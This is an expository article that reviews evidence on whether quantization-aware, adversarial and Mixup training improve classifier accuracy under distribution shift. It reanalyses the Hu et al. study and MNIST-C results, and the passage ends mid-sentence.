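# Do Quantization-Aware, Adversarial and Mixup Training Improve Accuracy Under Distribution Shift?

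## The question and the three training methods

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of several classes. Developers train it on labelled examples and usually test it on further examples from the same source. The share of these test examples it classifies correctly is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In use, the inputs often come from a different source, such as another camera, hospital or year. A systematic difference between the training data and later data is called a distribution shift, and the share of correct predictions on the shifted data is the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. OOD accuracy is usually lower than ID accuracy, sometimes much lower.

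Researchers have credited three training methods with raising out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Quantization-aware training (QAT) rounds the model's internal numbers during training, adversarial training uses inputs altered to cause errors, and Mixup uses blends of two examples. Hu, Guo and colleagues compared all three with ordinary training on four datasets in *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, and other groups have tested the methods one at a time. The question is whether any of the three beats ordinary training when the data change, and for which kinds of change.

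A synthetic shift comes from applying a known transformation to existing test data. Adding motion blur to a sharp photograph imitates a moving object, and a fog filter imitates bad weather. The CIFAR-10-C benchmark applies 19 such transformations to the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. A natural shift comes from how people collected the data. The iWildCam dataset, for example, consists of animal photographs from camera traps (automatic cameras) around the world. Its OOD test photographs come from cameras absent from the training set, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. This distinction follows *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which uses "natural" only for datasets of unmodified images.

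Each of the three methods trains a model to tolerate a precisely defined disturbance. Quantization-aware training introduces rounding errors of known size, adversarial training changes each pixel's brightness by up to a fixed limit, and mixup blends images in known proportions. Distribution shifts such as fog or a new camera do not fit these definitions. A network that tolerates one kind of disturbance may have learned to rely on more robust image features, which could also help it under distribution shift. Or it may tolerate only that disturbance and have lost some accuracy.

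The broadest evidence on carry-over comes from Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, under 213 conditions. Robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, and training on larger and more varied data helped most with natural shifts. However, the testbed covers only photographs, and a pattern across dozens of techniques may not hold for each one.

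### Standard training

The baseline for every comparison is standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Let θ stand for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Let (xᵢ, yᵢ) be the i-th of n training examples, an input with its label, and let L be a loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. Standard training seeks the θ that minimises the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

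For classification, L is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. It is 0.22 if that probability is 0.8 and 1.20 if it is 0.3. At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the average loss changes with each weight), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup* that this average depends only on the model's behaviour at the n training points. A large network can bring it close to zero by memorising those points, whatever it does on other inputs. The three methods address this by changing different symbols in the formula. QAT replaces θ with a rounded copy, adversarial training replaces x with a perturbed copy, and Mixup replaces both x and y with averages.

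### Quantization-aware training

QAT began as a remedy for a side effect of compression. Networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take up memory and drain the battery on a phone. Engineers therefore convert the weights, and often the activations (the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer), to integers of 8 bits or fewer. Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021).

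Rounding a trained model in this way is called post-training quantization. At 8 bits, it often reduces accuracy only slightly. In experiments by Nagel and colleagues, the compact image network EfficientNet lite had an accuracy of 75.42% on ImageNet before rounding and 75.25% after rounding to 8 bits. Its accuracy fell to 71.24% with 4-bit weights and a single step size for each layer's weights.

In *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) at Google designed a training procedure to "preserve end-to-end model accuracy post quantization". Their stated aim did not include accuracy under distribution shift. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Quantization Meets OOD* that later QAT methods also focused on ID accuracy, so any OOD benefit would be a by-product.

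The rounding needs a step size s and a number of bits b. In its common symmetric form, a weight w becomes

ŵ = s · clip( round(w/s), −2ᵇ⁻¹, 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1 )

Here "round" picks the nearest integer, and "clip" replaces an integer outside the limits with the nearer limit. The limits are −128 and 127 at 8 bits, and −4 and 3 at 3 bits.

Suppose a weight w of 0.30 is rounded to a grid that covers roughly −1 to 1. At 8 bits the step s is 1/128, the quotient w/s is 38.4, and the rounded weight is 38/128, or about 0.297. At 3 bits the step is 1/4, the quotient is 1.2, and the rounded weight is 0.25, so the error grows from about 0.003 to 0.05. Inside the grid, the rounding error never exceeds half a step, which is about 0.004 at 8 bits and 0.125 at 3 bits.

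Clipping can cause larger errors than rounding. At 3 bits with a step of 0.25, a weight of 0.95 gives a quotient of 3.8, which rounds to 4. The largest allowed value is 3, so the network uses 0.75 instead. A larger step would bring 0.95 within range but would make the grid coarser for all the other weights.

Jacob and colleagues put this rounding into the forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into a prediction, and kept the unrounded weights in floating point. The loss therefore reflects the rounded network. This causes a problem in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The slope of the rounding function is zero except at the jumps between rounded values, where it is undefined, so the true gradient can't be used to determine which way to adjust a weight.

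The usual remedy takes its name from Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. They call it the straight-through estimator and credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass rounds as before, while the backward pass proceeds as though rounding had a slope of 1. With clipping, the rule for one weight is

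∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂ŵ if w lies within the range of the grid, and 0 otherwise.

The computer stores the 3-bit weight from the earlier example as 0.30 and uses it as 0.25. If the gradient at the rounded weight is −0.4 and the learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of each update) is 0.1, the stored weight moves to 0.34. That still rounds to 0.25, so the weight in use does not change. Another update of the same size takes the stored weight to 0.38, past the halfway mark of 0.375, and the weight in use becomes 0.50. Small updates thus accumulate in the stored weight until they change the rounded one. The weight of 0.95, which is above the grid's top value of 0.75, receives no gradient.

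Practitioners use the straight-through estimator even though it is biased. Bengio and colleagues note that it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but that this is not guaranteed with more layers. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* that a large class of more complex estimators trains a network in almost the same way as this one, after adjusting the starting weights and learning rate.

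Engineers usually start QAT from a network already trained by standard methods, so the QAT model may simply have had more training than its baseline. Results at one bit-width also need not hold at another, because the bit-width determines how much rounding disturbs the weights. Eight-bit rounding barely changes them, whereas 3-bit rounding changes them a good deal, which is why researchers discuss it in connection with flat minima (weight settings where small changes raise the loss only slightly).

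### Adversarial training

Adversarial training comes from computer security. An attacker can often make an accurate classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

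In adversarial training, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most while changing no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation radius. The outer minimisation fits the weights to the perturbed images. Adversarial training therefore minimises the worst loss in a small box around each training point, whereas standard training minimises the loss at the point itself.

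Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent. One step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓL) )

The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its sign, and changes each pixel by η in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value.

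For CIFAR-10, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, they used ε = 8 and seven steps of η = 2 from a random starting point within the box. For example, earlier steps might have moved three pixels from their original values of 100, 150 and 200 to 107, 144 and 200. If the gradient at these pixels is 0.03, −0.01 and 0.002, its signs are plus, minus and plus, so the next step moves the pixels to 109, 142 and 202. The first pixel is now 9 levels from its original value, which exceeds the radius of 8, so the projection returns it to 108. The other two are within the radius and stay where they are. After the last step, the program computes the ordinary loss on the perturbed image with the original label and updates the weights as in standard training.

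A variant that needs less computation takes a single step of size ε. When the radius was large, networks trained this way overfitted to the narrow set of perturbed images that a single step produces, did poorly on clean images, and still had no robustness to the multi-step attack.

The radius matters as much here as the bit-width does in QAT. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Each pixel could therefore change by up to 30% of the range from black to white, compared with about 3% on CIFAR-10. A fog filter can easily change pixels by more than 3% of the range, but in a smooth pattern that isn't optimised to cause errors. Tolerance of small worst-case changes does not obviously imply tolerance of large changes that aren't chosen to cause errors, or the reverse.

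Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images. A wide residual network (a standard design for image recognition) reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 test images after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. On MNIST the drop was slight, from 99.2% to 98.8%. Small networks trained against strong attacks sometimes failed to learn anything and predicted the same class for every image. On photographs, an adversarially trained model may therefore start several points behind a model with standard training, and its tolerance of disturbances has to make up that difference before it shows any gain on an OOD test.

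### Mixup

Zhang and colleagues proposed Mixup to curb memorisation and sensitivity to adversarial examples, and to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. The program pairs training examples at random, draws a weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains on the averages

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label is a list of class probabilities. With two classes, a cat is (1, 0) and a dog is (0, 1). If λ is 0.9 and a pixel is 100 in the cat photograph and 200 in the dog photograph, the mixed pixel is 110 and the mixed label is (0.9, 0.1). The cross-entropy loss is −0.9 ln p(cat) − 0.1 ln p(dog). A prediction of 90% cat and 10% dog gives a loss of 0.33, while a more confident prediction of 99% cat and 1% dog gives 0.47. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the proportions of the blend.

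The weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α sets how even the blends are. With α = 1, every λ is equally likely. Larger values favour half-and-half mixtures, and as α approaches 0, Mixup approaches standard training. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they found gains for α between 0.1 and 0.4, and underfitting for large values.

A common choice is α = 0.2, which mixes most pairs only slightly. Integrating the density shows that one of the two examples supplies at least 90% of the mixture in about two thirds of draws, and at least 99% in about 42%. Only about 6% of draws fall between 40:60 and 60:40. In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe the effect as slightly perturbing a clean image towards another. They add that λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network hardly ever trains on an untouched image with an untouched label.

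Mixup assumes that the correct label changes linearly between any two inputs. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example where this assumption fails. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, each equally likely, and the true label is the square of the input. Standard training with a model of the form b + wx² recovers the true function exactly, with b = 0 and w = 1. Mixing the points −1 and 1 in equal parts gives the input 0 with the label 1, although the correct label is 0. Over all pairs, the mixed labels exceed the true values by 2/9 on average, so training on them moves the model away from the true function even if it starts there. Mixup therefore changes what the model fits as well as supplying more data, and whether this change helps depends on how the classes are positioned relative to one another.

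Zhang and colleagues found that Mixup reduced the CIFAR-10 test error of an 18-layer residual network from 5.6% to 4.2%. Because Mixup tends to raise accuracy on ordinary test images and adversarial training tends to lower it, their OOD results are harder to score.

### Three ways to score a method

Raw OOD accuracy is the simplest score, and it suits a practitioner who wants the fewest errors on shifted data. Taori and colleagues use "relative robustness" to mean the gain in raw OOD accuracy that a method gives over the same model without it. Another score, the drop, is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. It measures stability, but it makes weak models look better than they are. For example, a classifier that guesses at random has no drop.

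Effective robustness tries to separate the two quantities, and it rests on an empirical regularity. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks, and plotted the OOD accuracy of each against its ID accuracy. On many shifts the points fell on a line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ m · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + c

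Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a point of accuracy is harder to gain. The slope m and offset c depend on the shift and are the same for all models. The line accounted for 99% of the variance (R² = 0.990) for CIFAR-10 models tested on the fog images of CIFAR-10-C, and 99.6% for ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the test set. Changing a model's size, regularisation or training length moved it along the line but seldom off it.

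More recent image models show the same dependence. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing image disturbances, attributes the higher OOD accuracy of the larger DeiT3 image networks to their higher ID accuracy, because size correlated negatively with OOD accuracy (−0.36) when ID accuracy was held fixed. Similarly, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that a larger training sample from the same source raises accuracy without changing effective robustness.

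Write β(a) for the OOD accuracy that the line predicts at ID accuracy a. The effective robustness of a model f, in the definition of Taori and colleagues, is its height above the line:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. It uses a line with slope 1 and offset −0.5 in probit units, and compares a standard model with model A, whose training method raises ID accuracy, and model B, whose training method lowers it. All other figures are percentages or percentage points.

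| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop | OOD accuracy on the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.0 | 78.3 | 11.7 | 78.3 | 0.0 |
| A | 95.0 | 86.0 | 9.0 | 87.4 | −1.4 |
| B | 84.0 | 76.0 | 8.0 | 69.0 | +7.0 |

Ranked from best to worst, the models are A, standard, B by raw OOD accuracy; B, A, standard by accuracy drop; and B, standard, A by effective robustness. A is the best choice for deployment. B is the one to study for a training method that does more than raise accuracy in general, although it makes more errors on the shifted data than the standard model does. Taori and colleagues hold that a useful method should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. A lacks positive effective robustness, and B lacks positive relative robustness.

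The line has exceptions, and they are directly relevant to the three methods. Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points. The shift moves the clouds in a random direction and rescales them. When the data have many dimensions, a linear classifier fitted without knowledge of that direction falls almost exactly on the probit line.

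If the shift also changes the shape of the clouds, the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy no longer holds, and training choices can alter OOD accuracy independently of ID accuracy. Plain Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images has this effect. The linear fit had an R² of only 0.44, but giving the noise the same covariance (the same pattern of variation across pixels) as the images raised it to 0.93. A training method should therefore be able to change OOD accuracy more under noise than under fog.

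Another exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the test hospital is absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% OOD. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features together can make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative. On iWildCam, the fit was loose for networks trained from scratch (R² = 0.536), while networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line (R² = 0.881), so a model's effective robustness there depends on which line is used as the baseline.

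Measuring effective robustness also requires enough standard models to draw the line. Hu and colleagues used two network designs per dataset. A study of that size lets readers compare raw OOD accuracy and the drop, and check whether ID accuracy moved in the same direction. But if OOD and ID accuracy both rise, readers can't tell whether the OOD gain is larger than the ID gain would predict.

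## One study that compares all three methods on four datasets

Hu and colleagues studied how often a network and its compressed version give different answers, especially on shifted data. Software such as Google's TensorFlow Lite and Apple's Core ML compresses trained networks for use on phones. The team examined the training method as one possible influence on how often the two versions disagree. They report their results on OOD accuracy in a single paragraph, but the results can be compared directly because the same team applied the methods to the same networks and test sets.

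Hu, Xie and colleagues first reported the experiments in a 2022 preprint, *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*. The version that Hu and colleagues presented in 2023 at CAIN, an AI engineering conference, gives the same counts.

### Datasets, networks and training

The study covers two datasets with synthetic shifts and two with natural ones. The team trained two networks on each dataset, but the paper compares training methods for only one network per dataset, which is listed first in each row below.

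| Dataset | Training examples | Networks and their accuracy on clean test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | LeNet-5 (98.87%), LeNet-1 (98.62%) | MNIST-C |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | ResNet-20 (87.44%), Network in Network (88.27%) | CIFAR-10-C |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 5,000 | LSTM (83.78%), GRU (83.14%) | CR and Yelp reviews |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 129,809 | ResNet-50 (75.78%), DenseNet-121 (76.01%) | Photographs from other cameras |

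The shifted digits come from *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), which alters the MNIST test images in 15 ways, including blur, rotation, fog and a zigzag line drawn across the digit. The two text networks judge whether a review is favourable. CR is a collection of customer reviews, and Yelp is a website where people mostly rate local businesses.

For the two synthetic shifts, the study uses small networks, LeNet-5 with about 108,000 weights and ResNet-20 with about 274,000. ResNet-20's clean accuracy is also well below that of the wide residual network that Mądry and colleagues used. Small networks can fail to learn under strong attacks, so the study may understate how much adversarial training can help larger ones.

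For adversarial training on images, the team used projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts pixels. For the reviews, they used probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), which replaces individual words. In one review, replacing "well done" with "considerably perform" changed the network's prediction.

The team set Mixup's α to 0.2 throughout, so on CIFAR-10 they used a milder form of the method than Zhang and colleagues did.

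The study tested QAT less broadly than the other two methods. TensorFlow's QAT tool could not handle some layers, such as batch normalisation (which rescales the activations), so the team left these out of the rounding. The tool also did not support recurrent networks, which process a review word by word. Both text networks are recurrent, so the study has no QAT results for reviews, and the camera-trap images are the only natural shift on which it tested QAT.

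The paper does not report the perturbation radius for adversarial training, the bit-width for QAT or the severity level of the CIFAR-10-C images, which are choices that can decide a result. It refers readers to a project website for detailed settings.

### Wins and losses against standard training

Hu and colleagues measured the accuracy of each model before compressing it and counted the test sets on which each method beat standard training. On MNIST, the counts were 12 of 17 for QAT, 5 for adversarial training and 6 for Mixup. On CIFAR-10, they were 5 of 20 for QAT, 8 for adversarial training and 12 for Mixup.

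QAT thus did best of the three on digits and worst on small photographs. Across the two datasets, QAT beat standard training on 17 of the 37 test sets, adversarial training did so on 13, and Mixup on 18, all fewer than half. The paper concludes that no method deals consistently with the loss of accuracy under synthetic shift.

The results were different on the natural shifts. Adversarial training raised accuracy on both sets of shifted reviews, and the team suggests this may be because the attack's replacement words also occur in those reviews. Only Mixup raised accuracy on the shifted camera-trap images, although the methods might rank differently on a score such as macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally. These results come from only three test sets, too few to conclude much from how often each method helped.

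### Clean images among the test sets

Some of the test sets in these totals contain no shift. Hu and colleagues refer to 42 shifted sets in the abstract, but the preprint lists 17 test sets for MNIST, 20 for CIFAR-10, 3 for IMDb and 2 for iWildCam, which add up to 42 only when each dataset's clean test set is included.

The MNIST total includes the clean images twice. The paper describes MNIST-C as having 16 types of transformation, but Mu and Gilmer selected 15. The sixteenth is "identity", which returns the image unchanged. It is listed as a subset in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.mnistc*, part of PyTorch-OOD, a software library for OOD tests.

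The paper's compression results confirm the duplication. For both LeNet networks and all four compression methods, the clean set and the identity set show the same change in accuracy and the same number of changed predictions. For example, when TensorFlow Lite rounds LeNet-1 to 8 bits, accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points and 14 predictions change on each set. Without the clean sets and their duplicate, the study has 37 shifted test sets: 15 for MNIST, 19 for CIFAR-10, 2 for reviews and 1 for camera traps.

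A method that beats standard training on the clean MNIST digits also beats it on the identity set, because the images are the same. If QAT did so, 10 of its 12 MNIST wins are on the 15 shifted sets. If not, all 12 are. By the same reasoning, adversarial training won on 3 or 5 of the 15 shifted sets and Mixup on 4 or 6. In CIFAR-10, the clean images appear only once, so QAT won on 4 or 5 of the 19 shifted sets, adversarial training on 7 or 8, and Mixup on 11 or 12.

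### Could the counts be due to chance?

A sign test gives a first answer. Suppose that a method makes no difference, so that each test set is like a fair coin toss between it and standard training. The test asks how often the tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the observed count, in either direction. For 12 wins in 17, the probability is

p = 2 · [C(17,12) + C(17,13) + … + C(17,17)] / 2¹⁷ = 2 · 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

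Here C(17,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 test sets out of 17, and the factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven results against the method. A result this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. For QAT's 5 wins in 20 on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 2 · 21,700 / 1,048,576, or about 0.04. Where the table's last two columns give two values, the first applies if the method beat standard training on the clean images and the second if it did not.

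| Method and dataset | Wins, all test sets | p | Wins, shifted sets only | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAT, MNIST | 12 of 17 | 0.14 | 10 or 12 of 15 | 0.30 or 0.04 |
| Adversarial, MNIST | 5 of 17 | 0.14 | 3 or 5 of 15 | 0.04 or 0.30 |
| Mixup, MNIST | 6 of 17 | 0.33 | 4 or 6 of 15 | 0.12 or 0.61 |
| QAT, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 20 | 0.04 | 4 or 5 of 19 | 0.02 or 0.06 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 8 of 20 | 0.50 | 7 or 8 of 19 | 0.36 or 0.65 |
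| Mixup, CIFAR-10 | 12 of 20 | 0.50 | 11 or 12 of 19 | 0.65 or 0.36 |

QAT's good result on digits looks either unremarkable or fairly unlikely to be luck, depending on how it did on the clean images. The lowest p-value in the table is for CIFAR-10 and counts against QAT, but it is weak evidence, because one of six comparisons may well look unusual by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving 0.008, and no p-value in the table is that low.

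These p-values are only illustrative, because the sign test assumes that the results on different test sets are independent. All 17 results for a method on MNIST compare the same two networks, one trained by that method and one by standard training. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so one run can happen to produce a network that handles noise well and beats the standard one on several noisy test sets, while a second run of the same method might lose on all of them.

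The test sets also share their images. Mu and Gilmer applied every MNIST-C corruption to the same MNIST test digits, so an oddly written 7 can cause an error in each version. In CIFAR-10-C, the corruptions also overlap, since four of the 19 are kinds of noise and five are kinds of blur. MNIST-C has less overlap because Mu and Gilmer chose its 15 corruptions from 31 candidates partly to avoid groups of corruptions on which networks perform similarly.

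A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the outcomes on n test sets have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent ones. With 20 test sets and a correlation of 0.3, that is 20 / 6.7, or about three. Five wins in 20 would then be less than one standard deviation below the expected ten, and nobody would find that surprising. The actual correlation is unknown, so the correct p-value is unknown as well.

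A better test would treat training runs as the trials. The team would train each network several times with each method, average each run's accuracy over the shifted sets and compare the averages. If one method had the higher average in all six of six pairs of runs, a sign test would give p = 0.03. Hu and colleagues mention no repeated runs, random seeds or significance tests, although they write in the preprint that no method has a "significant advantage" over standard training before compression.

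The second network on each dataset can partly substitute for repeated runs. If QAT also had the highest accuracy on most test sets with LeNet-1, its lead with LeNet-5 would be less likely to come from a lucky run. The team trained these second networks so that the results would not depend on one design, but their accuracies under each training method are on the project website rather than in the paper.

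### How large the wins are

Counting wins gives a narrow win the same weight as a heavy loss. A method that beat standard training by 0.1 points on each of 12 test sets and lost by 10 points on each of the other 5 would win on 12 of 17, but its average accuracy would be 2.9 points lower. Differences this unequal occur on MNIST-C, where one of Mu and Gilmer's adversarially trained networks was 12.6 points more accurate than a standard one on images reduced to their edges and 52.7 points less accurate on brightened images.

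Hu and colleagues show the accuracies in a chart without printed values, and its axis for the digits and small photographs has marks only at 40, 60 and 80%. Readers can see large gaps but can't judge differences of half a point. The count also has no category for ties, so a method that equals standard training on a test set gets no win there.

Narrow wins may also reflect the choice of test images. Suppose that two networks are equally good overall, and that on 400 of 10,000 test images one is right and the other wrong. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of images alone, so a win by 0.1 points would mean little. Retraining the networks would add further variation.

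Even rounding a finished network can change its accuracy by more than this. When the team compressed the standard ResNet-20 to 8 bits with Core ML, its accuracy fell by 2.67 points on images with Gaussian noise and rose by 1.98 points on images with zoom blur. If some of the CIFAR-10 wins are smaller than these changes, the number of wins could differ for the compressed models that people would actually use.

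### Stability after compression

The study's clearest result in favour of QAT concerns compression. The team compressed each image network in four ways, using both TensorFlow Lite and Core ML to convert it to 8-bit integers and to 16-bit floating-point numbers. For each dataset, they averaged the size of the accuracy change, regardless of direction, across all test sets, including the clean one.

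QAT models changed by the same amount as standard models or less in 10 of 12 settings (three image datasets times four kinds of compression). The largest improvement came with Core ML's 8-bit version on CIFAR-10, where the average change was 0.89 points after standard training and 0.05 after QAT. In the same 12 settings, adversarial training matched or improved on standard training 8 times and Mixup 5 times. Averaging the paper's figures over the four kinds of compression gives these changes, in percentage points:

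| Dataset | Standard | QAT | Adversarial | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| iWildCam | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

QAT was the most stable on digits and small photographs, and adversarial training was the most stable on camera-trap images. QAT's advantage over standard training depends heavily on one CIFAR-10 setting, where it reduced the change from 0.89 to 0.05 points. Across the other 11 settings, the average change is 0.17 points for both. In one of those 11, TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit version on CIFAR-10, QAT increased the change from 0.20 to 0.77 points.

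Hu and colleagues also counted disagreements, the inputs that a network and its compressed version classify differently. Distribution shift made these more common. TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit rounding changed 14 of LeNet-1's 10,000 predictions on clean digits and 542 on foggy ones. Most disagreements occur where a network gives its two most likely classes similar probabilities, so that a small change in the weights can reverse their order. QAT reduced disagreements on the shifted sets after compression with TensorFlow Lite, possibly because it exposes the network to such changes during training.

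The worst failure in the study was in DenseNet-121, a network outside the printed comparison. It lost 18.96 points on clean camera-trap images and 10.91 on shifted ones when TensorFlow Lite rounded it to 8 bits after standard training. QAT is meant to prevent this kind of loss, but the paper reports QAT results on iWildCam only for ResNet-50, which was already fairly stable.

Stability under compression is a different property from OOD accuracy. It measures how closely a network's rounded copy matches the original, so a network that misclassifies most foggy images can still be stable if its copy makes the same mistakes. The measure also counts accuracy gains as instability. For example, 8-bit rounding with TensorFlow Lite raised the standard ResNet-50's accuracy on the shifted camera-trap images by 1.09 points, which increased its average change.

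Hu and colleagues' results show that QAT can make a model more stable under compression without making it more accurate. On CIFAR-10, QAT was at least as stable as standard training under three of the four kinds of compression, but it had higher accuracy on only 5 of 20 test sets. On iWildCam, it was more stable under three of the four and did not raise accuracy on the shifted images.

Corruption also changed accuracy much more than compression did. In Mu and Gilmer's tests, a simple network with standard training fell from 99.2% on clean digits to an average of 91.2% on MNIST-C, a loss of 8 points, while compression changed LeNet-5's accuracy by about 0.1 points on average. A developer who has to compress a network needs to know how accurate the compressed version is on shifted data. For example, if compression lowers a standard network's accuracy on noisy photographs from 80.0% to 79.1%,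 and a QAT network's from 78.0% to 77.9%, the standard network is less stable but still makes fewer errors.

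## Corrupted digits: why adversarial training fails on MNIST-C

Hu and colleagues found that adversarial training beat standard training on only 5 of 17 digit test sets. Mu and Gilmer show where adversarial training fails by reporting the accuracy of one standard network and three adversarially trained networks on each MNIST-C corruption.

MNIST-C has 15 corruptions. Shot noise adds grain, and impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white. Glass blur and motion blur smear the digit, while shear, scaling, rotation and translation deform or move it. Brightness lightens the whole image, fog adds an uneven haze, and stripe inverts the pixels in a vertical band down the middle. Spatter hides small patches of the image. Dotted lines and zigzags run across it, and Canny edge detection reduces the digit to its outline.

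Mu and Gilmer gave each of their 31 candidate corruptions a single strength, tuned so that networks made more errors but a person could still read the digit. The 15 they selected also had to be plausible in practice. The other 16, which include reduced contrast and full inversion, are in a separate file in their data release.

### Accuracy on each corruption

The first adversarially trained network in the table uses the PGD procedure of Mądry and colleagues. The other two share a different design, B. One trained on PGD perturbations and the other on perturbations that a second network, the generator, learns to produce. All figures are percentages.

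| Test set | Standard | PGD, design A | PGD, design B | Generator, design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.22 | 98.40 | 98.45 | 98.93 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 98.38 |
| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 57.47 | 55.72 | 50.26 |
| Glass blur | 94.01 | 93.93 | 94.19 | 94.74 |
| Motion blur | 93.67 | 93.53 | 92.42 | 92.95 |
| Shear | 97.68 | 97.02 | 97.36 | 97.39 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 85.93 | 91.91 | 92.30 |
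| Rotate | 93.73 | 91.51 | 91.45 | 92.52 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 44.64 | 10.36 | 31.03 |
| Translate | 56.33 | 53.75 | 60.36 | 58.88 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 62.54 | 80.20 | 76.31 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 65.21 | 50.08 | 62.31 |
| Spatter | 97.76 | 96.00 | 95.57 | 95.96 |
| Dotted line | 98.09 | 93.15 | 88.92 | 91.55 |
| Zigzag | 91.79 | 70.09 | 76.00 | 82.07 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 79.76 | 80.54 | 82.62 |
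| Mean | 91.21 | 80.06 | 78.86 | 81.14 |

Based on these mean accuracies, which include the clean digits as a sixteenth test set, the adversarially trained networks make 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the standard one. Over the 15 corruptions alone, mean accuracy is 90.7% for the standard network and 78.8%, 77.5% and 80.0% for the adversarially trained ones.

The adversarially trained networks beat the standard one on 1, 3 and 4 of the 15 corruptions. This agrees well with Hu and colleagues' count, which is 3 or 5 of 15 once the clean images are excluded.

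Five corruptions (brightness, impulse noise, stripe, fog and zigzag) account for 94% of the design A network's total loss against the standard network. On the other ten, it is only 1 point less accurate on average. The design B network with PGD training classified 10.36% of the brightened digits correctly, about the same as guessing. Accuracy on Canny edges, however, rose by more than 12 points in all three networks. The average loss therefore depends on which corruptions a benchmark includes, and a version of MNIST-C with more blur and fewer changes of brightness would show a smaller one.

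### Networks of the same design

Mu and Gilmer's standard network differs from the other three in both design and training, so the table can't separate the effects of each. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) compares each robust network with a standard network of the same design.

They tested Mądry and colleagues' network and two other robust networks. One was trained with a method that gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes to every pixel (the "certified" row below). The other was adversarially trained with an L2 limit, which caps the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, so an attack can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Rusak and colleagues also trained their own network on images with random Gaussian noise. Each arrow in the table runs from the standard network to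 its counterpart. The wins and ties are out of 15 corruptions, counted from accuracies rounded to whole percentages.

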